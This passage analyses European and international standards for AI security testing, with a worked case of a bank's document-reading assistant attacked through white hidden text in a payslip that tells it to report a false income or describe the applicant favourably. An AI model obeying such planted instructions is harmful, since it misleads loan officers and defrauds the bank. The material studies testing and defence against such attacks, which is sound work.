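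The clause on adversarial testing has the most detailed structure, with sections on identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and what the attacker knows. If it makes providers state whether they assumed an attacker with full or zero knowledge, buyers will be able to tell when two robustness figures are not comparable. An attacker's budget and number of attempts are also part of the threat model, and they can matter just as much, as the tests of agents showed.

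There are also sections on "model or algorithm exploitation testing" and on "composite and red-team testing". Composite testing probably means chaining attacks together. For example, testers could copy a model through its public interface and then use the copy to attack the original. If they tested each step separately, they could rate both as minor problems and miss the danger of combining them.

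The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection but has no separate section on testing for it. A provider can hardly claim that it is out of scope, but has to decide where to test for it. Prompt injection doesn't fit the draft's definition of an adversarial example, which requires "a small perturbation", because the attacker writes the whole message. It fits the broader definition of model evasion, so a provider could test for it there or include it in red teaming.

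The draft has no normative references, so none of its requirements depends on a method in another standard. Providers do not have to organise their tests according to TS 42119-2 or run them with AutoAttack. A good reason not to name an attack is that it could be obsolete before the next edition. But unless the three pages are much more detailed than seems likely, two laboratories could meet the requirements with attacks of very different strength.

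One of the draft's principles also lets providers apply alternative measures when a technique is not "reasonably attainable", and justify them in the technical documentation. A company that rents a language model may need this option, because its supplier won't hand over the parameters for a full-knowledge test. How much the principle weakens the standard will depend on who reads the justifications.

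### "Objective criteria" in less than a page

According to its scope, the document provides objective criteria for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal", which sounds like the acceptance criterion that the other documents lack. However, Section 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", takes up perhaps a third of page 39, since the two sections before it and all of the next clause also begin on that page.

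A table of pass marks for different systems and attacks could not fit there. A single pass mark could, but applying it to every high-risk system would make little sense. An attack success rate of 1% might be tolerable for a tool that sorts job applications if a person reads them all anyway, but far too high for a system that controls a machine. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page for the same draft, describes the draft as not specific to any sector. The page's summary also omits the promise of objective criteria.

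The section most likely requires providers to set and justify their own criteria, much as prEN 18228 leaves the acceptable level of risk to them. The phrase "a given vulnerability-related goal" also suggests this, because someone has to set the goal. Some criteria may also be in the clause on measures, which has more room for them.

Criteria of this kind would still be worth having because they hold each provider to its own limit, even though different providers may set different limits. Suppose a provider writes down before testing that no more than 5% of attacks may succeed, and then measures 7%. It has to improve the system or explain in its records why it changed the limit. Without a written limit, it could decide afterwards that 7% was fine.

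Readers of the draft could object to this during the enquiry but may have to wait for an answer. If a draft passes the enquiry and skips the formal vote, the committee will address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

### A bank's document-reading assistant

Suppose a bank rents a language model and uses it to build an assistant that reads loan applicants' documents, extracts figures such as monthly income, and writes a summary for a loan officer. The assistant can also look up customers' accounts. An applicant who earns €2,500 a month takes a genuine payslip, adds an instruction in white text on the white background to report the income as €5,200, and submits it. The loan officer can't see the instruction, but the assistant reads it.

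Under EN 304 223, the bank is a system operator, and also a developer because it has adapted the model. It must analyse the threats, but ETSI names only data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference there, so the bank has to identify the hidden-text attack on its own. The applicant doesn't clearly fit any of ETSI's roles. They are not an end-user, because they don't use the assistant. "Affected entities" would be the natural category, but ETSI defines these as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions, wording that is probably a mistake.

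The bank must also grant the assistant only the permissions it needs. The assistant needs to read only the current applicant's accounts, and an ordinary software test can check that it can't read anyone else's. This may be the most reliable test, because the access system either refuses the request or allows it, regardless of the hidden text. The bank must then rerun evaluations on the rented model and test the finished assistant before deployment.

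Under prEN 18282, the bank would be the provider if it puts the assistant into service under its own name. The bank would record that strangers send it documents every day (a circumstance or part of the environment), that the model reads text people can't see (a vulnerability) and that applicants can hide instructions in that text (a threat). To prevent the attack, the bank could turn each page into an image so that the assistant reads only what is visible. It could also detect hidden text by comparing the original document with the visible text, and have the loan officer check the income against the payslip as a control.

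The two standards would label the attack differently. Under the draft, it is an indirect prompt injection. If the bank stores the payslip in a collection that the assistant searches when handling later applications, the attack could also count as data poisoning, because the draft's definition includes data used in retrieval. ETSI's definition covers only training data, so the bank could report the same experiment as a poisoning test under the draft but not under ETSI's standard.

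The bank tests the assistant before adding any of these defences. Its testers write 40 different hidden instructions and put each into five payslips, making 200 documents. Six of the documents produce a false income, a success rate of 3%. A second team starts with the same 40 instructions but can read each summary and rewrite the instruction up to 20 times. It succeeds at least once with 14 of the 40, or 35%. If the bank's limit is 5%, the assistant passes the first test and fails the second. Either test would satisfy the two mandatory provisions of principle 9.

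| Decision | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 | What the bank might choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | The company's threat analysis | Clause 8 on threats, 11.5.4 on knowledge | One applicant, or a gang that rehearses on the same model |
| Which attacks? | Not specified | The relevant ones, under 11.5.2 | Hidden text only, or forged payslips as well |
| How many attempts? | Not specified | No section on it | 1 or 20 |
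| What counts as failure? | Not specified | No section on it | A false income, or also a flattering summary |
| What is the pass mark? | The company's risk tolerance | 11.9 | 5% of documents, or 5% of instructions |
| When to test again? | After major updates, as a recommendation | 11.2 on triggers | After every change to the model, or once a year |

Testers can easily overlook the fourth decision, because a program can compare the reported income with the payslip and they will be tempted to count only false figures. Hidden text could also tell the assistant to describe the applicant as unusually reliable, which might mislead the loan officer even if every figure were correct. To catch this, the testers need a person or another model to judge the summaries, and such judges make errors.

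The choice of attacker affects what the bank should do next. Suppose it receives 100,000 applications a year, 100 of them with hidden instructions, and loses €10,000 on each fraudulent loan. If 3% of the attacks succeed, it loses €30,000 a year. If the attackers are as persistent as the second team and 35% succeed, it loses €350,000. A loan officer who spent one minute checking the income on every application would need about 1,670 hours, which would cost roughly €67,000 at €40 an hour. The check is worth paying for if the bank expects the gang but not if it expects the lone applicant, and neither standard specifies which to expect.

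## Why agreement has been slow

Seven years after ETSI agreed to start work on security testing of AI, the bank still has to choose its own attacker, number of attempts and pass mark. Four explanations for the delay are plausible: the science is immature, committees are slow, many bodies share the work, and the people who could test AI systems lack access to them or a reason to test them. Evidence supports all four, but each explains a different part of what is missing.

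### Immature science

Bezombes and colleagues gave this explanation in a study for ENISA in March 2023, when ISO/IEC 5338 was still a draft. They began by arguing that AI is essentially software, so existing standards can deal with many of its risks if someone explains how to apply them. They meant ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 on information security and ISO 9001 on quality management. Quality standards, for example, already cover data manipulation without mentioning poisoning. If guidance pointed out that poisoning is a form of data manipulation, a carmaker would know that its existing checks on labels also protect its road-sign model.

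This approach has limits, because a company complies with ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 as an organisation. A carmaker could meet both and know nothing about how its model behaves under attack. Bezombes and colleagues also named gaps that guidance alone would not close:

- **Metrics and testing procedures.** Existing standards did not fully reflect the nature of machine learning. A model is never 100% accurate, has too many possible inputs for exhaustive testing, and may change its output a lot after a small change in input.
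- **Traceability.** Data and model components come from many sources and change along the way. Several standards and drafts covered this on paper, but few organisations dealt with it in practice.
- **Competence.** No standard adequately described the skills an organisation needs to test, audit or certify AI systems.
- **Unfinished research.** Scientists were still working on adversarial examples, certified robustness and data poisoning. Their results were often not comparable, so it was unclear which methods worked under which conditions.

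Models that keep learning from the data they receive in use are an extreme case. A laboratory that tested a spam filter of this kind on Monday could not vouch for it on Friday, because spammers might have poisoned the data it learned from in between. Someone would have to keep validating the data, reassessing the risk and perhaps renewing the certificate, and in 2023 researchers were still working out how to do that.

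Three years later, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) described much the same problem in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda for the whole field. They saw no consensus on what to test and no reliable tools for many attacks specific to AI, and they expected some kinds of assessment to need technical breakthroughs. The problems with oracles, coverage measures and adaptive attackers support their view.

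But immature science can't explain every gap in the standards. Even without a breakthrough, a standard could require testers to state what the attacker knew, how many attempts they made and what they counted as a success. The testing provisions of EN 304 223 don't require this. Since 2020, researchers have also had AutoAttack, a common minimum test for image classifiers.

### Slow committees

Standards bodies usually work by consensus, which is slow, as Becker, Junginger and colleagues pointed out in *AI at work* (2021). The table compares the progress of two documents with the release of some well-known models. For ISO/IEC 27090, the start date comes from ISO27001security, the dates of the drafts from DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025) and *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026), and the publication date from ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026).

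| Date | Model release | ISO/IEC 27090 | ETSI TR 104 066 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | | | ETSI agrees to start work |
| June 2020 | GPT-3, a large language model | | |
| June 2021 | | | Date of the newest research cited |
| 2022 | ChatGPT, a public chatbot (November) | Work begins | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, a more capable language model | Preparatory stage | "Stable draft" |
| July 2024 | | | Publication |
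| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers | | |
| October 2024 | A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that can operate a computer | | |
| April 2025 | | Enquiry draft | |
| June 2026 | | Final draft | |
| 14 October 2026 | | Publication | |

ISO/IEC 27090 took at least 27 months to reach the enquiry draft and another 18 to reach publication. Most of that time went into writing, though quicker voting might have saved a year. *AI security standard 27090*, a post on the ISO27001security site, says an ISO standard usually takes three years or more, while risks and controls in this field change daily. Even so, ISO/IEC 27090 covers prompt injection, which few people had heard of when the work began in 2022.

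The ETSI report lists 41 dated references. Their median year is 2018, and 26 of them are from 2017 to 2019. The newest is a case study of traffic sign recognition. The references' age matters little for image classifiers but a lot for chatbots and agents, which came into wide use later.

The age of the ETSI report seems to be due more to a slow handover, during which nobody added newer research, than to a long search for agreement. Bezombes and colleagues listed the text as a "stable draft" in March 2023, sixteen months before publication. In between, the group that wrote it closed and a new committee took over. Countries did not have to reach a consensus, because only ETSI's own technical committee has to approve a technical report.

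ETSI took only eight months to turn its baseline requirements from a technical specification into the standard EN 304 223. According to techUK, the companion specification on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, was still in development when the standard came out. So ETSI agreed on general duties faster than on how to check them. Slow procedures alone don't explain that difference, because they would have delayed both.

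### Many bodies, many definitions

ISO and IEC divide their joint work on computing among subcommittees (SCs). SC 42 has dealt with AI since 2018, and SC 27 deals with information security. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC similarly divide this work between two joint technical committees (JTCs).

| Body | Its part in AI security |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | AI standards, including the life cycle, risk management and, with the software engineers, testing |
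| ISO/IEC SC 27 | Information security standards, including ISO/IEC 27090 |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European AI standards, some of them adopted from SC 42 |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 13 | European cybersecurity standards, many of them adopted from SC 27 |
| ETSI TC SAI | EN 304 223 and the testing report TR 104 066 |
| NIST | A taxonomy of attacks, a risk framework and evaluations of agents |
| OWASP | A security guide and a scoring system for agents |

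Security testing does not fall wholly within any one of these remits. Robustness, for example, is both a quality of an AI system and a defence against attackers. Bezombes and colleagues warned that AI and cybersecurity committees might each write their own, conflicting standards for it. They cited a catalogue of more than 250 documents on AI from standards bodies, and saw "very little consistency" among the bodies' activities. They also found it almost impossible to read most documents still in development, which makes it hard for one committee to notice that another is doing the same work.

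ETSI later tried to map all the organisations involved. A draft of the result, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI_TC); Global Ecosystem* (2024), describes insularity as common among them and lists nine definitions of AI. One, from guidelines by national cybersecurity agencies, covers only machine learning. Another, from ISO/IEC, covers any engineered system that generates outputs, such as recommendations, for goals that people have set. A program that rejects loan applications by fixed rules would be AI under the second definition but not the first.

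These differences affect what gets tested. EN 304 223 covers systems that rely on deep neural networks, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). A spam filter based on a simpler statistical model would fall outside its scope, although a spammer can poison that filter too.

In April 2026, several organisations formed a group called MOSAIC to coordinate their work. The group's press release, GlobeNewswire's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), names OWASP, NIST, the training institute SANS and the Cloud Security Alliance among the founders, but not ISO, ETSI or CEN-CENELEC. The participants intend to share their plans and agree on definitions of safety, security and risk, but not to write another framework. OWASP has contributed a taxonomy that links terms and controls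 across standards.

The bodies writing these documents are less divided than they appear, because some of the same people work in several of them. Van der Veer, for example, led the work on ISO/IEC 5338, founded OWASP's AI guide and is co-editor of the security standard for the EU's AI Act. The documents also draw on each other, as ISO/IEC 27090 does on ISO/IEC 5338. Division is a good explanation for the conflicting vocabulary and duplicated effort but a poor one for the missing pass marks, since a single worldwide committee would still have to decide how many successful attacks are too many.

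### Access, incentives and skills

A full-knowledge test requires the model's parameters, which suppliers of commercial models rarely hand over. Governments have obtained some access by agreement. In slides from March, NIST (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which developers of the most advanced models let it evaluate the models before release. These evaluations concern national security, including cyber, chemical and biological risks, so they don't help a laboratory that wants to test a bank's AI assistant.

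Gekker and colleagues argue that trade secrets should not limit the scope of an assessment, especially for high-risk systems. They suggest using assessors with security clearance, showing the most sensitive material to fewer people and setting strict rules for handling data. But some useful tests don't require access to a model's parameters. Participants in the 2025 red-teaming competition, for example, succeeded against every model using only text.

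Incentives may matter more. A developer pays for a test and suffers if the result is bad, so it has reason to prefer an easy test. Buyers could demand better tests, but in a 2025 World Economic Forum report cited by Gekker and colleagues, only 37% of organisations had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deployment. Assessors also have a conflict of interest when the company they assess is their customer. The agenda proposes rotating assessors and separating audits from paid advice, as US law has done for financial auditors since 2002.

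Qualified testers are also scarce. ISC2, a non-profit that certifies security professionals, expects to offer its first AI security exam in early 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (2026). The exam will partly fill the competence gap that Bezombes and colleagues identified in 2023. But it certifies individuals rather than laboratories, and only one of its six domains covers testing, along with threats and life cycle management.

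### How experts ranked the problem

Testing could also have lagged because people in the field think other work is more urgent. The agenda by Gekker and colleagues gives some evidence. They interviewed five of the 30 experts they invited and listed about 60 possible projects. Fourteen workshop participants (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then added to the list and scored the projects.

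Each participant rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to reflect how the scoring guide described them, and averaged them. "Develop assessment and auditing protocols for AI companies and systems" scored 36.83 and came seventh, up from eighth after the researchers merged two projects on sharing information. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI came first with 46.89.

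The conversion gives a rating of 5 enormous weight. Twelve raters, for example, would produce this score if four gave a 5, four a 4, two a 3 and two a 2:

(4 × 100 + 4 × 10 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 12 = 442 / 12 ≈ 36.83.

If one expert had given a 4 instead of a 5, the score would have been 29.33 and the project would have dropped out of the top ten. The experts also disagreed about this project more than about most. Seventh place is therefore a rough sign that they considered assessment important, and small differences in rank mean little.

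The protocols did better on cost-effectiveness. For this, seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing work on it:

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1)).

On this measure the protocols ranked second of 68 projects, behind a public collection of AI security resources. So the small number of assessment methods doesn't seem to be due to a belief that they would be useless or too expensive.

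The scores don't show why participants voted as they did, and the reasons in the agenda come from its section writers. On assessment, they argue that regulators and auditors have no practical way to verify compliance with the many existing frameworks, and that companies can't reliably judge the security of AI systems they buy. Three authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such assessments and helped design the interviews and the workshop. The agenda discloses this and says that independent reviewers knew of the conflict. The section writers' argument agrees with the study by ENISA, an agency that doesn't sell assessments. However, the ranking is based on the votes of a small group that the researchers recruited largely through their own networks.

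### The case against a standard method now

Some of this evidence suggests that a standard test would be premature. If a committee standardizes a weak test, companies may keep using it long after attackers have found new methods. If a standard had included AgentDojo's published attacks in late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have earned a certificate shortly before CAISI's new attacks exposed its weakness.

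A fixed test also encourages companies to do only what is needed to pass. Gekker and colleagues refer to the economist Charles Goodhart, known for observing that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. For example, a mail provider that has to block 200 listed messages can train its filter on those 200, pass, and do no further work. It would then have spent its security budget on getting the certificate, and its customers would trust the filter more than before.

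Supporters of a standard can reply that a dated, revisable method is better than none, because without one each developer chooses its own test and buyers can't compare the results. An edition number would at least show which version of the method produced a result. With a label such as "September edition, 15 attempts", buyers would have known not to compare Claude Opus 5's July and September scores.

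Bezombes and colleagues similarly thought committees could draft first standards in some immature areas, such as the robustness of neural networks, if they updated the standards regularly as research progressed. *AI security standard 27090* likewise predicts that ISO will improve its standard in later editions. But revisions will help little if each takes four years, as the first edition of ISO/IEC 27090 did.

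ISO can move faster by publishing a technical specification, which according to Becker and colleagues requires agreement only among its authors. CEN and CENELEC also have an accelerated procedure. In March 2025, NIST started a project to write "zero drafts", early texts meant to speed up the creation of standards, and chose testing and evaluation as one of the first two topics. It has since released a detailed outline.

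A committee could also keep the list of known attacks in a separate document, like the supplement suggested for ISO/IEC 5338, and update it every few months. The standard itself could require testers to keep some attacks secret and to search for new ones aimed at the system under test. This would answer most of the objection, because a developer could no longer pass by training on the list. It would not produce a pass mark, and the objection still applies to setting one, since a mark chosen today would be based on attacks that may soon look weak.

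### The comparison with penetration testing

Ordinary software has no universal pass mark either. In a penetration test, a company hires testers to break into its systems and agrees with them on what they may attack and for how long. The testers report each weakness with an estimate of its severity. The company fixes the serious ones and often pays for a second test. Three moderate weaknesses might be acceptable for a museum's website but not for a hospital's patient records.

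Some industries add their own rules. PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards, requires companies to run a penetration test at least once a year, fix the exploitable weaknesses it finds, and test again to confirm the fixes. It doesn't set an attack success rate, such as 1%, below which a company counts as secure. People who refuse to call AI security testing a discipline until it has such a threshold are asking more of it than of conventional testing.

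However, repeating a test reveals less about a retrained model than about a corrected program. An email assistant retrained to resist one hostile message may still follow a slightly different one. Gekker and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend penetration testing to the servers and networks that AI runs on, but much harder to assess whether a model's internal behaviour matches its developer's claims.

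They also call for studies of whether different assessors reach consistent results and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents. A committee could use such studies to decide which parts of a test are ready to become requirements.

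## What makes organisations follow a standard

Standards bodies can't punish a company that ignores their documents. A company follows a standard because a law, a customer, an insurer or an assessor gives it a reason to, or because it already uses another standard that builds on that one. ISO/IEC 5338 can gain influence in most of these ways, but ETSI's TR 104 066 can do so in fewer, because it contains no requirements for a law or contract to cite.

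### From a voluntary text to an obligation

Legislators have two main ways to get organisations to follow a standard. They can copy its provisions into law, as Britain and Australia have done for smart devices. Or they can write a general duty and presume that companies following an approved standard have met it, as the EU usually does.

A customer can require a standard by contract even if no law does. A carmaker buying a road-sign model could require its supplier to conform to ISO/IEC 5338, and the supplier would then have to document its data and monitor the model. Requiring conformity to ETSI's TR 104 066 would not oblige the supplier to do anything, but the carmaker could take a technique from the report and add the details ETSI left out. For instance, the supplier might have to run the Square Attack with up to 5,000 queries per image, limit changes to 8 brightness levels out of 255,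 and deliver the model only if fewer than 5% of the attacks succeed. This clause would still not cover attacks that use stickers, so the contract's value depends on how well the buyer has identified the threats to the model.

Insurers could reward testing with lower premiums, but the savings may not yet cover the cost of a test. If a company pays €40,000 a year to insure against losses from its email assistant, and a thorough security test costs €25,000, a 10% discount would save it €4,000 a year. To justify a much larger discount, the insurer would need claims records showing that tested systems cause smaller losses, and records of attacks on AI are limited.

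A standard can also spread through other standards. In September 2024, the Information Technology Industry Council published *INCITS/ISO/IEC 5338*, an identical American edition of the life cycle standard. This makes the text easier for American buyers to cite but obliges nobody to follow it. ISO/IEC 27090 draws on ISO/IEC 5338, and prEN 18282, the draft European security standard, takes its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, with small changes. But ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance and prEN 18282 has no normative references, so neither requires organisations to follow the standard it draws on.

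| Route | ISO/IEC 5338 | ETSI TR 104 066 |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | Would need the Commission to approve it and cite it in the Official Journal | Cannot become a harmonised standard, because it is a technical report |
| Contract | A buyer can require conformity | A buyer can require named techniques but has to add the limits and the pass mark |
| Certification | An assessor can check processes and records, and a consultancy already sells such assessments | No requirements to check |
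| Insurance | Could show that a company keeps the records an investigator would need | Results could inform a price if the insurer sets a goal |
| Other standards | ISO/IEC 27090 builds on it | Other documents could use it as a source of techniques |

Contracts look like the best way to get organisations to follow both documents. But they also demand the most of the buyer, and a small company renting a model from a large supplier may have no power to negotiate.

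### What the EU's AI Act offers a company that follows a standard

The security duty in Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. The article also lists the five groups of threats that prEN 18282 covers, which explains the draft's unusual structure.

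Article 15(5) contains no numbers. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. The law therefore requires something like an acceptance criterion but lets the provider choose the number.

Article 40 gives companies a reason to use standards, because the law automatically treats companies that rely on a standard as compliant once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first asks a European standards body to write a standard, then reviews the text and, if satisfied, cites it.

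Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains that a product that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply unless someone shows otherwise. The bank's document-reading assistant passed one test, in which 3% of attacks succeeded, and failed a harder one, in which 35% did. If the bank had followed a cited standard and reported the first test, a regulator would start by assuming that the assistant was secure enough, but could use the second result to challenge that assumption. Without a cited standard, the bank could still comply, but it would have to show for itself that the assistant was secure enough.

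Makers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, can also generally assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise they need an outside body to do it. Most providers of other listed high-risk systems assess their own products whether or not they apply the standards.

The Commission has so far cited one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, which gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). It covers how an organisation defines, implements and maintains its quality management system (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gives no presumption under Article 15(5), so it doesn't help a provider show that its model resists attacks.

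### The delayed security standard

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes how CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the standards on high-risk systems. The table also lists later events and CEN's planned publication date for prEN 18282.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission extends the deadline to August 2025 |
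| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026 |
| May 2026 | The enquiry on prEN 18282 begins |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 |
| 12 January 2027 | Planned publication of the security standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as biometrics and recruitment |
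| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI used as a safety component in regulated products |

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC asked for a small drafting group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. It also decided to skip the formal vote on any draft that passed its enquiry.

ETUC reports that two weeks earlier the technical boards had postponed all new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the enquiries are over, and a working group must deal with the comments on its drafts before it starts anything new. The pause probably helped the requested standards, but a proposal for a separate European standard on attacking language models would have had to wait.

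The enquiry on prEN 18282 in Germany closed on 15 July 2026 (DIN, 2026). As of 21 October, European Parliament Research still listed every requested standard except the one on quality management as under development, so no provider could rely on prEN 18282 for a presumption of conformity.

Publishing the security standard won't change that on its own, because the Commission also has to cite it. CEN-CENELEC announced EN 18286 at the end of July, and the Commission cited it in October. If the security standard appears on 12 January 2027 and the Commission takes about as long to cite it, providers will have a cited text around the end of March. That would leave them about eight months to test their systems and fix any problems before the first duties begin.

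Those duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* says the delay was meant to allow time for harmonised standards and other support. Slow drafting of the standards has therefore delayed the legal duties as well as the guidance on how to meet them.

A high-risk system already in service on the relevant new date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act lists the evaluation of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the duties could apply to the bank's assistant, although the bank might argue that the assistant only prepares documents for a loan officer. If the bank deployed the assistant in November 2027 and didn't change its design, it might avoid the duties for years. Whether the duties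 applied could then depend on whether a supplier's update to the underlying model counts as a significant change.

According to Mondaq, the AI Act applies directly to motor vehicles only to a limited extent and relies on vehicle legislation to incorporate its requirements. A carmaker's duty to prevent attacks such as the altered stop sign, probably the best-known example of an attack on AI, will therefore come mainly from vehicle rules.

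### Speed and openness

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), it would cut the average time to develop a standard from about six years to four. It would also allow more use of alternative technical specifications and make certain standards cited in EU law free to read. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal.

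ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years. Making standards free to read might help sooner, because the price of prEN 18282 is negligible for a large supplier but may deter an independent researcher who could point out a weak test.

Faster drafting can also make the process less open. CEN-CENELEC defended the small drafting group by noting that working groups would see each draft and that the enquiry would be open to everyone. But without a second vote, critics may have to wait for the next edition. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026).

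### Questions to AI companies before any standard exists

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Harmonised standards could give providers of these models a presumption of conformity too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It instead refers providers to a Code of Practice that it considers comparable. European Parliament Research points out that the code cannot give providers this presumption.

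The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web (October 2026) in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. It had no harmonised security standard to compare the answers with, so its officials have to judge for themselves whether a test was strong enough. What they accept could influence other companies before any standards committee finishes its work.

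### The British code of practice

The UK has no equivalent of Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act. Its government published a voluntary Code of Practice on AI cyber security in January 2025, and ETSI used it as a basis for EN 304 223. In January 2026, techUK, a trade association for technology companies, reported that the government would soon update the code to match the finished standard and wanted more companies to adopt it. After that update, a company that follows either the code or the standard should have little trouble following the other, but it has no legal duty to follow either.

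In January, ETSI was still developing TS 104 216, the companion specification on assessing conformity. It could make EN 304 223 more useful to buyers, depending largely on what assessors have to check. If they only need to see a dated test report, a developer would pass even if every attack on its system had succeeded. That developer would probably fail if assessors had to repeat some of the attacks and compare the results with a limit the developer had written down.

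The EU's security standard, prEN 18282, would also become a British standard once CEN approves it, because the British Standards Institution belongs to CEN, whose members have to adopt every European Standard without changes. The presumption of conformity is part of EU law, however, so it would help a British company that sells its system in the EU but not one that sells only in Britain.

### Smart devices as a precedent

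ETSI EN 303 645, a security standard for connected consumer products such as cameras and toys, shows how a voluntary text can become binding. It began in 2018 as a British code of practice with 13 guidelines. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a European Standard in 2020. Britain then put part of the standard into law with the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, and the duties took effect in April 2024.

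Australia followed with its Cyber Security Act 2024. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that rules under the act, which are based on EN 303 645, took effect on 4 March 2026 and bind manufacturers and suppliers of internet-connected consumer devices. It also reports that Australia often adopts or adapts ETSI standards.

EN 304 223 has so far followed the same path as the device standard. It went from a British code with 13 principles to a technical specification and then a European Standard in under a year. Once it was a European Standard, the device standard took nearly four more years to gain legal force in Britain. At that pace, parts of the AI standard would become binding in late 2029.

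But the comparison doesn't hold for testing. Britain made only three areas of the device standard compulsory, and Australia chose the same three. Manufacturers may not ship devices with a shared default password, must publish a way to report security flaws, and must state how long they will provide security updates. An inspector can check each of these in minutes, and any other inspector would get the same answer. The password rule also still works when attackers know about it.

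AI systems resist prompt injection to varying degrees, and the result depends on who attacks and how often. A legislator looking for equally simple rules in EN 304 223 would probably choose the duty to document public training data or the duty to carry out some test. Both would be easy to enforce, but customers wouldn't learn from either how often attacks succeed.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, may be a better model. ETSI has drafted 17 standards for it, each for one product category, such as password managers, smart home assistants or connected toys. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, the drafts set minimum security features, and several require secure default settings, modern cryptography and a list of software components. The act takes full effect in December 2027. The European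 Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first supporting standard to 18 November 2026.

prEN 18282, by contrast, has to suit every high-risk system, from exam marking to border control. A standard for a single category could be far more specific. One for email assistants might require a person's approval before the assistant sends an attachment to a new address. An assessor could check that feature with ordinary software tests. It would not measure the model's resistance, but it would avoid the need to agree on a pass mark for it.

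### What the new certificates test

Assessors have begun to get accredited without waiting for harmonised standards. In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch accreditation council had made it the first accredited certification body for biometric systems under the AI Act. DEKRA can assess systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or sort them into categories. It urged manufacturers to obtain certificates before August 2026, a deadline the EU later moved to December 2027.

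The British Standards Institution launched three assurance schemes in October. In *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, Singal (2026) describes them as covering high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management, and links them to growing demand for independent testing. All three could cover attacks, most obviously the risk management scheme, but a buyer should ask whether testing under the performance scheme included them.

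One of the institution's existing certificates, for a facial recognition system, shows why the question matters. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*, the assessors tested the system on controlled data sets, checked it for bias, looked at how it coped with degraded data, and reviewed its governance over the life cycle. Degraded data might mean a blurred or badly lit photograph, which is a different problem from someone wearing glasses with a pattern designed to fool the system.

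In Germany, the TÜV organisations, best known for inspecting cars, plan to offer joint AI certificates from 2027. TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*, an earlier announcement from their association, had given the end of 2026. mobiFlip's *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* describes three certificates:

- **AI Core Check** covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems that are not high-risk.
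- **AI Risk Coverage** examines how a provider limits the risks of a particular use, through documents and site visits.
- **AI Assurance** adds tests of selected properties, such as resistance to unexpected inputs.

By this description, only AI Assurance includes tests of how a system behaves under difficult inputs, so a customer who sees "TÜV-certified" in an advertisement would need to know which certificate it was. Even then, "unexpected inputs" could mean a blank page or text in a foreign language rather than a hostile document.

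TÜV SÜD, one of these organisations, acknowledges that there are few established procedures for using AI test results to assess conformity. It has partnered with QuantPi, whose platform gives statistical guarantees about a system's behaviour without access to the model's parameters. This could be an advance in testing machines that have to cope with rain, dust or unusual objects. But a statistical guarantee usually applies to inputs like those in the sample, not to ones that an attacker has tuned, as the spammer did.

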